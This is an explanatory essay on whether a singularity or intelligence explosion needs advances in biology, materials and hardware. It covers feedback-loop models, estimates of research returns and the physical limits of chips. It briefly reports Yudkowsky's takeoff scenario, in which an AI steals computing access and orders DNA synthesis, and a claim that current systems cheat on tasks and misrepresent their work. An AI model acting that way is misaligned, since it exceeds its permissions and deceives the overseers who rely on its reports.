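# Does the Singularity Depend on Progress in Biology, Materials and Other Sciences?

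## What is being asked, and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that life before it is a poor guide to life after it. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses people at research, including research into AI itself, and progress then moves at the machines' pace. Some writers hold that progress in AI could bring about the singularity by itself, while others hold that it would stall, or never begin, without better computer chips, a deeper understanding of the brain, long series of laboratory experiments, or changes in the economy and government.

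This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean. People use "singularity" for at least three different events, and an event may need a science to start but not to continue. Someone who says the singularity needs biology and someone who denies it may both be right if they mean different events.

### Good's argument and Vinge's four routes

The argument behind most of these accounts comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind,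 and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Later writers have doubted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It requires each gain in a machine's intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the machines it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for this assumption, the "proportionality thesis". If the gains shrink from one round to the next, the process gradually stops. Good's argument also leaves out the work of building the better machine, which includes learning to make any new kind of chip it runs on. A better program for existing computers avoids that difficulty, though training and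 testing it still take computing power.

Good thought AI would depend on other sciences only until the first ultraintelligent machine was built. He wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, to design that machine. His paper offered its own theory of these, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that the brain works through assemblies of cells. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, and Good declined to guess on what principles.

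The idea survives in nearly its original form. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists small steps towards it: AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code of new AI systems. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) put Good's phrase into the title of their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

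Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to spread the word "singularity" with a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, named four routes by which technology might produce intelligence greater than human:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
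- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

He wrote that everything on this list except the last depends in large part on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved remarkably steadily for decades, and based largely on that trend, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

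That tally of three routes for hardware and one for biology is a little too neat, as Vinge's own examples show. He considered wiring a computer into the optic nerve, which might carry about a million bits per second. But he noted that engineers would first have to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and then place a huge web of electrodes with great precision, so a route he had classed as hardware also needs a good deal of neuroscience. He also suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI, since in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved.

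### Three events under one name

An *intelligence explosion*, as people now use Good's term, happens when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. A *technological acceleration* is a large and lasting speed-up of economic growth and of progress in many technologies, including medicines, batteries and building methods as well as AI. A *transformation of social life* is a change in how people work, govern themselves, live and die so deep that earlier experience is useless as a guide.

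Yudkowsky writes that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup", although many people call such a speed-up a singularity. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which firms can run scans of human brains as software, a technique called whole brain emulation, and can therefore turn computers into skilled labour at will. The world economy then doubles within months, but there is no intelligence explosion, because nobody in the model is smarter than people already are or designs a smarter successor.

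The reverse could also happen. AI systems might become much better within a year, but only at writing code and proving theorems, while drug trials and power station construction continued at their old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the intelligence explosion, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings, which allows for one happening without the others.

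Older uses of the word tend to be about technology and society. Vinge cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in the 1950s, in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and changes in "the mode of human life" that seemed to approach "some essential singularity". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

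Many definitions combine machines surpassing human intelligence with the scientific acceleration expected to follow. Tsukamoto (2015), in *編集にあたって*, an editor's introduction in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, describes computers that surpass human intelligence and then advance science, so that progress suddenly accelerates and problems that had looked hopeless are solved within a few years. Tsukamoto uses "singularity" to mean this sudden acceleration, and regards it as a necessary consequence of machines surpassing people. Much of the dispute is about that inference, because it holds only if a shortage of intelligence was the main limit on scientific progress.

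Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* defines the singularity more broadly, as the emergence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as wide as a person's, plus the transformation of the human condition that comes with it. A companion chapter, *What is the Singularity?*, describes that emergence as one step in a sequence. Earlier steps include progress in nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and changes in how people manage technology. On a definition this wide, we would expect the singularity to depend on other sciences.

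Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that grows to infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, but none of the three events requires it.

### Starting, continuing and having effects

A science can be a prerequisite for an event in different ways. The event may need it in order to start, to continue, or to have its effects on the world.

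Yudkowsky's most dramatic scenario, which he calls a "hard takeoff", illustrates the difference. An AI system improves quickly by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to far more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time the easy improvements run out, it can predict the structures of proteins, so it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins they make to construct molecular factories, and uses those to build much faster processors. The first part of this scenario needs no new physics, chemistry or biology, but the rest needs a great deal of new biochemistry, which the AI supplies, apparently with very little trial and error. Many people accept the first part but doubt the rest.

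In Vinge's account, whether a singularity starts at all can depend on hardware. He describes an August 1992 workshop, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants debated how much raw computing power a brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. If they were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements, and the result would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress. In this example, neuroscience only helps forecasters estimate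 how far away the goal is, since engineers would need faster machines whether or not anyone understood the neuron.

Everyone in this debate can agree that AI relies on past science, since today's chips are built on many decades of physics and chemistry. They disagree about whether the singularity needs *new* discoveries outside AI, or could happen with the physics, chemistry and biology that people already have. An intermediate possibility is that AI progress has to wait for more chip factories of a known design. Building these takes money, machinery and time, but no discovery, so AI progress would then depend on industry and not, strictly, on materials science.

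### Is the singularity "a field of its own"?

People sometimes answer this question by calling the singularity a field of its own. This can mean either that the event has its own causes, which lie within AI research, or that the singularity is a subject of study with its own questions.

The Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was called before 2013, supports the claim about causes. It suspected that AI is "primarily a software problem" that will require new insight, and that the steady improvement of chips will not solve it. Vinge's emphasis is nearly the opposite. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do not assume that intelligent machines will be conscious, or that human-level intelligence can run on a conventional computer design. They point out that a machine can reshape the world intelligently without being conscious, so on their account an intelligence explosion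 does not have to wait for a science of consciousness. This reduces what the explosion needs in order to start, but leaves open how much computing power it would use and how soon anyone outside AI would notice.

The claim about a subject of study refers to "singularity studies", which the Japan Society of Singularity Studies and others present as an academic discipline. Its researchers draw on information science, robotics, social informatics, economics, philosophy and ethics to study how social systems change as AI advances rapidly. Their topics include the ethics of AI, communication and coexistence between people and AI systems, and the redesign of social institutions. The field is young, and its members have not yet settled its theories, research methods or curriculum. *Viewing Singularity from Various Perspectives* (2018), a paper from the annual conference of the Japanese Society for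 Artificial Intelligence, describes discussions of the singularity as often ambiguous or limited to a single point of view, and calls for a wider range.

The existence of singularity studies as a field is no evidence that the singularity would happen independently of other sciences. Climate science is its own discipline, yet the climate depends on oceans, volcanoes and coal. If anything, singularity researchers draw on many disciplines, which suggests that they expect the singularity to depend on other sciences.

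Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, argues in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that writers on the singularity tend to predict the future from trend lines without examining the state of the sciences involved. He begins by denying that technology has accelerated at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime; he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered less. This argument is mostly anecdotal, and its conclusion depends on which inventions one counts, but his objection to trend lines does not rely on it. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Nordmann sees no reason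 to expect the same curve in biotechnology or cognitive science, where nobody can carry out such a plan.

Nordmann gives two examples. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this and expected the interfaces to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann says they ignored the intense concentration needed to send each bit. Researchers would have to know much more about how particular thoughts relate to physical processes in the brain before they could remove that burden. His other example is the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood. Doctors can't do much with the extra data, or use it to improve diagnosis, without great advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology.

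Vinge's date is open to this objection because he took it largely from a hardware curve. Good's argument is much less open to it because it describes a mechanism rather than a trend, and that mechanism could operate even if technology had been slowing down for fifty years. Nordmann also treats the missing advances in physiology and the rest as work that someone else must do first, without asking whether sufficiently capable AI systems could do it themselves.

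### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Whether they could do it depends on how thinking combines with the other inputs to research. Economists call two inputs *complements* when more of one is of little use without more of the other, and *substitutes* when one can replace the other. A *bottleneck* is the input or step that limits the whole process however much the others improve.

For example, a household might have a washing machine that takes 90 minutes and a dryer that takes 60. Both can run at once, so a finished load comes out every 90 minutes, and the washer is the bottleneck. If the family buys a washer that takes 30 minutes, a load comes out every 60 minutes, because the dryer is now the bottleneck. The washer and dryer are complements, so even a one-minute washer would give them only one load an hour. A clothes line is a substitute for the dryer, and on a sunny day a family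 with enough line can get the full benefit of the new washer.

In science, AI would speed up the thinking, as the faster washer sped up the washing, while experiments, trials and construction would be the slow step, like the dryer. When the family's washer became three times as fast, their output rose by half, so a bottleneck can allow a real gain while keeping it far below the speedup of the improved part. How far below depends on whether simulation, better theory or cheaper tests can stand in for slow experiments, as a clothes line can for a dryer. People who expect other sciences to delay a singularity generally think intelligence and experiment are complements, while those who expect AI to race ahead think intelligence can substitute for much of what now looks indispensable.

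### Five positions

- **AI research alone is enough.** AI systems that find better algorithms and data could start an intelligence explosion on existing computers and keep it going, with no new discoveries in other sciences.
- **Chips, materials and energy must also advance.** Improvements in software would soon run short of computing power, so an intelligence explosion could continue only if hardware and the electricity supply kept improving as well.
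- **Brain science and nanotechnology must come first.** People cannot build the machines that would start a singularity until they understand how the brain produces intelligence and have tools fine enough to study it, a view associated with Ray Kurzweil, who forecast the singularity for about 2045.
- **AI comes first, and other sciences then set the pace.** An intelligence explosion might start inside AI research, but a technological acceleration would go only as fast as experiments, clinical trials and factories allowed.
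- **All of science and society must move together.** A singularity that transforms social life needs many sciences, industries and institutions to change at the same time, and AI is only one of them.

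## The view that AI research alone is enough

Some people think AI research alone could set off an intelligence explosion because its experiments run on computers that already exist. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and chip designers have to wait for a factory to make their chips, but AI researchers can write code, run it and look at the scores. If AI systems could do all of this work themselves, they could make better AI systems without any new discovery in biology, physics or materials science.

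Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument at length in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) makes a similar case. Its 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, so the two works are not independent. The others include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research.

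### Why the work could feed on itself

Both works separate hardware from software, which here covers algorithms, training data, code and the way researchers organise their work. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because its feedback loop is short. A company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction. They also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work companies automate, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

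The new workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

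This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ones might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and the huge workforce would arrive later, as the software became more efficient.

The claim is that an intelligence explosion could start, and continue for some time, on existing computers. People who hold this view do not say that medicine or manufacturing would speed up to match. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

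### The feedback loop as an equation

A sudden increase in the number of researchers would speed up progress at first. Progress might not keep getting faster, though, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that the same computers can run two such systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need 3 months to write six papers, four systems need 4.5 months to write 18, and progress gradually slows. If instead the second doubling takes three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas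 get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces growth:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is research labour, and c is a constant. The other two symbols describe what holds research back:

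- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or get in each other's way.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

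Next, suppose that AI systems do all the research and the supply of compute stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. We can therefore replace L with A in the equation, which gives:

dA/dt = c′ × A^(1+λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the percentage growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

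The table shows what happens with two values of β when λ = 0.6, the value that Davidson and Tom Houlden use in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Fifth doubling | 0.57 | 1.74 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 | 3.48 |
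| First ten doublings together | 5.8 | 20.2 |
| All doublings together | 7.7 | no limit |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 1.5, they take less than six times as long as the first doubling alone, and in theory infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 times as long. When r is 0.75, ten doublings take about 20 times as long as the first, and progress keeps slowing down.

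Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before machines have taken over any of the work. If efficiency is growing at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the equation implies that efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. So if research effort in a field doubles every four years and software efficiency every two, r is 2.

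Chan and colleagues take the estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They measured effort by counting the papers in each field, and measured output using existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved.

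The central estimate of r is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. If the model behind these estimates is right, there is a 90 percent probability that r for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

Ho and Whitfill have doubts about the data. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in many language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software had progressed steadily.

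In a second method, they used OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight because they estimated that it took about two thirds of the research money. On their figures, these combined inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1. A further correction, for compute that stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, would cut all their estimates by two thirds, leaving them all below 1.

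Estimates of r may also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools. Including these would raise r. Gains in ability might also raise it, if one brilliant researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Davidson and Houlden try to allow for all of this, starting from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision:

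1. They double it to 2.8, because developers can use more efficient training to make a system more capable as well as cheaper.
2. They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training.
3. They reduce it to about 3, and then to 1.7, because in their scenario the supply of compute no longer grows.
4. They reduce it to 1.2, because they expect returns to get worse as software approaches its limits.

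They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, and estimate a probability of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate at first. Their adjustments are sensible, but most are partly guesswork and their effects multiply. Without the doubling in the first step, for instance, the same calculation would end at about 0.6. Together, the estimates suggest that r is near 1, but the data are too poor to show whether it is above or below 1.

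### How fast progress could become

If r is above 1, the speed of the explosion depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. Chan and colleagues average the values for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the recent pace, and calculate that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

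That value of λ is surprisingly high, because λ is supposed to measure duplicated effort, which should keep it at or below 1. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so we can learn much more about r than about λ from the history of a field.

If we keep the same r but set λ to 0.6, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 37 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become about a million times as efficient by then, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation.

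There may not be room for that much improvement. Davidson and Houlden guess that, once AI has taken over AI research, training efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16 before reaching its limits. The first factor of 10,000 comes from a comparison with people. A human brain may perform about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, while they assume that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. The rest is their judgement of how far machines could surpass the brain at learning. Nobody would need to understand the brain to make these gains, since the comparison only helps forecasters guess their size.

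Davidson and Houlden then simulate many combinations of their assumptions. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These results depend on r and on the assumption that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.

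### Ord's objection

In the equation, efficiency can reach a mathematical singularity. But Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real feedback loops are much less likely to behave this way.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in the second equation, 1+λ−β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.2. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

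Ord objects that the equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it can never fall below some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of generations can pass before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains are.

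A can therefore reach infinity only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The gains can be small, as long as their sum grows without limit. Ord gives an example in which the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, and A still reaches infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n units instead, A never reaches infinity, even if every generation multiplies it by 2^A.

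Eth and Davidson had already considered that training the most powerful systems can take months. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

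Ord accepts that generation times could fall greatly but thinks they would eventually reach a minimum. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system improves its own "scaffold", the program that gives it instructions and tools. But he doubts that this could achieve much while the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

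He thinks a plausible course would begin with AI shortening the generation time, which would make growth faster than exponential. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential, though still very fast, then level off as the software approached its limits.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date. He argues that no series of measurements can confirm or rule out a mathematical singularity unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

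An intelligence explosion doesn't need the curve of progress to become vertical. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the curve would become vertical, but it does little to show that an intelligence explosion cannot happen.

### How much AI research is automated

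All these calculations assume that machines do the whole job. Their share of the work is rising quickly at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI says practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says it uses AI assistance in almost all its work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

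These are the companies' own measurements, and they do not show how much faster research has become. If AI systems did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74 percent as long as before, so the company would complete projects about a third faster. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it, citing an analysis by Cunningham and colleagues (2026).

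People who hold this view expect much more automation within a few years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. This length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that take people several months. This extrapolates far beyond METR's longest tasks, which Ord notes take people about 16 hours. A project lasting months may also need abilities that these tasks don't test.

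Current systems also have weaknesses that such measurements can hide. Chan and colleagues write that these systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But one automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

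Chan and colleagues add that today's systems still cannot do some tasks at all, so people have to do them. AI may master the engineering before it can run a whole research project unaided, although in some situations it already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. As long as people have to do what AI cannot, research labour cannot grow in proportion to software efficiency, and an r above 1 would not be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

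## The view that chips, materials and energy must also advance

The calculations behind a software-driven intelligence explosion hold the supply of chips fixed. People who think hardware must also advance expect that, if the chip supply stays fixed, software will improve quickly for a while and then stall, because the gains available on existing chips run out or because researchers lack the compute to test new ideas. In that case, an intelligence explosion could start without advances in physics, materials science and engineering, but it would need them to continue.

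Recent history gives this view some support, because hardware has contributed to the growth of *effective compute* alongside software. This measure combines the two, so a company can double it either by using twice as many chips or by making its software twice as efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade, computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten.

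Without growth in hardware, effective compute would have risen 27-fold in three years instead of more than 1,000-fold. Software progress would have to more than double in speed to make up the difference. But most of the hardware growth came from spending rather than better chips, so these figures are stronger evidence that AI has depended on industry than that it has depended on new science.

### Three feedback loops

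AI could also improve its own hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two hardware loops to the software loop described in the previous section.

In the *chip technology* loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same factories then make better chips. These run more capable AI systems, which improve the next chips. In the *chip production* loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

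The table gives their estimates. The figures for room left come from Forethought's companion research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes its methods as rough.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI would improve | Algorithms, data and code | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | The number of chips and factories |
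| Delay of one turn | About 3 months, to train a new model | Many months | Years, to build a factory |
| Room left before physical limits | About 10^12 | About 10^6 | About 10^5 on Earth, 10^14 with all the sun's energy |
| Chance that the loop would accelerate by itself | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |

The delay in the chip technology loop comes mostly from manufacturing. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that the industry needs roughly a year to print as many chips as it had made in all previous years combined.

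The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns diminish less. If robots can build every part of a factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Leaving out regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops.

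They expect companies to automate the loops in the order of the table. Chip research is harder to automate than software because chip companies pass much of the knowledge from master to apprentice, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments are physical. Chip production also requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. So if the software loop is too weak, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would come later and build up more gradually. It would also involve more countries, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, while the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

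Materials science plays a small part in this account. Davidson and colleagues accept that its discoveries can take a very long time to reach a chip factory, but they think chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress. They also expect AI to shorten these delays once quicker improvements have made it more capable. In their fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems then find faster ways to make chips and build factories. This is plausible while engineers are refining familiar kinds of chips, but less convincing once they need a new kind of device, because further progress may then depend entirely on slow materials research.

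### How much room is left

Multiplying the three estimates gives a possible 10^23-fold increase in effective compute with the energy available on Earth, or about 10^32-fold with all the sun's energy. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has improved ability about as much as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that continued, a 10^23-fold increase would produce roughly eight such jumps, four of them from software alone.

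The software estimate comes from the earlier comparison with a human lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes a training run ten times as large, of 10^29 operations. This gives a range from 10^9 to 10^15, and Forethought takes the midpoint.

Thermodynamics limits the energy efficiency of conventional chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat. At ordinary temperatures, a joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so a perfect conventional chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement. *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

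Present technology could deliver only a small part of that improvement. Forethought cites an estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient. The remaining factor of 15,000 would have to come from devices that nobody yet knows how to manufacture. If energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, as computing power per dollar does, the 200-fold gain would take about 13 years. If AI made chip research ten times as fast, it would take about 16 months, after which new physics and materials would become the bottleneck.

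Forethought bases its production estimate on energy. It calculates that AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing that much energy would require covering a large part of the planet with solar panels, so people would almost certainly stop the expansion long before it reached a physical limit. The remaining factor of a billion would require machines in space that collect all the sun's output. These figures show that physics allows a great deal of growth, but not how much of it people could achieve.

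### What other disciplines would have to supply

Chips have improved for decades mainly because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, onto each one. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that this progress has already stalled or will soon reach fundamental physical limits, depending on the measure. Some of the remaining obstacles require discoveries, and the rest only more engineering and construction.

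Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, a process called *lithography*. The finest detail a machine can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the range of angles over which its mirrors collect it. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Engineers can still print somewhat finer detail by using wider mirrors or printing each layer in several passes. A much shorter wavelength would require a new light source, new mirrors and new light-sensitive coatings, all of which would take basic research.

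Transistors may stop shrinking even if lithography improves, because very small ones leak current when they are supposed to be off. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* cites a warning from the chip industry's technology roadmap that transistors are approaching a minimum useful size, whatever tools manufacturers use. For now, manufacturers can control the leakage by wrapping the gate, the part that turns the current on and off, all the way around the channel the current flows through. They can also stack transistors on top of one another. Replacing silicon with a material only a few atoms thick might allow smaller transistors. Laboratories have made individual transistors this way, but nobody knows how to make billions of them reliably on one chip.

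The copper wires between transistors are a separate problem. As they get narrower, electrons collide more often with their sides and with the boundaries between the copper crystals, so resistance rises and signals travel more slowly. This effect is weaker in metals such as ruthenium and molybdenum. Since these candidates are known, the work is mostly learning to deposit them cleanly and cheaply, although a much better conductor would still have to be discovered.

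Faster transistors are of little use if data reaches them too slowly. Most computers keep data in memory and move it to a separate processor, and the time and energy this takes is known as the von Neumann bottleneck. In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers considers it a basic constraint on progress. Dan Fu, who works on the low-level code that runs AI models, disagreed with him in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu argued that developers leave much of existing hardware's performance unused, and that today's models do not yet reflect the newest chips.

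Fu has a good point about the next few years, but the gains from using a chip better are limited. If software uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity, perfect software would run at most 2.5 times as fast. Manufacturers already reduce the memory bottleneck by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor. A larger change would be to carry out calculations inside the memory, which would require new devices and perhaps new materials.

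Engineers put chips closer together through *packaging*, the methods that join processors and memory into a single unit. The shorter connections save time and energy, but the closer spacing concentrates heat. Data centres can remove more of that heat by replacing air cooling with liquid that flows over or near the chips. Packaging and liquid cooling are both difficult engineering, and they need better manufacturing more than new science.

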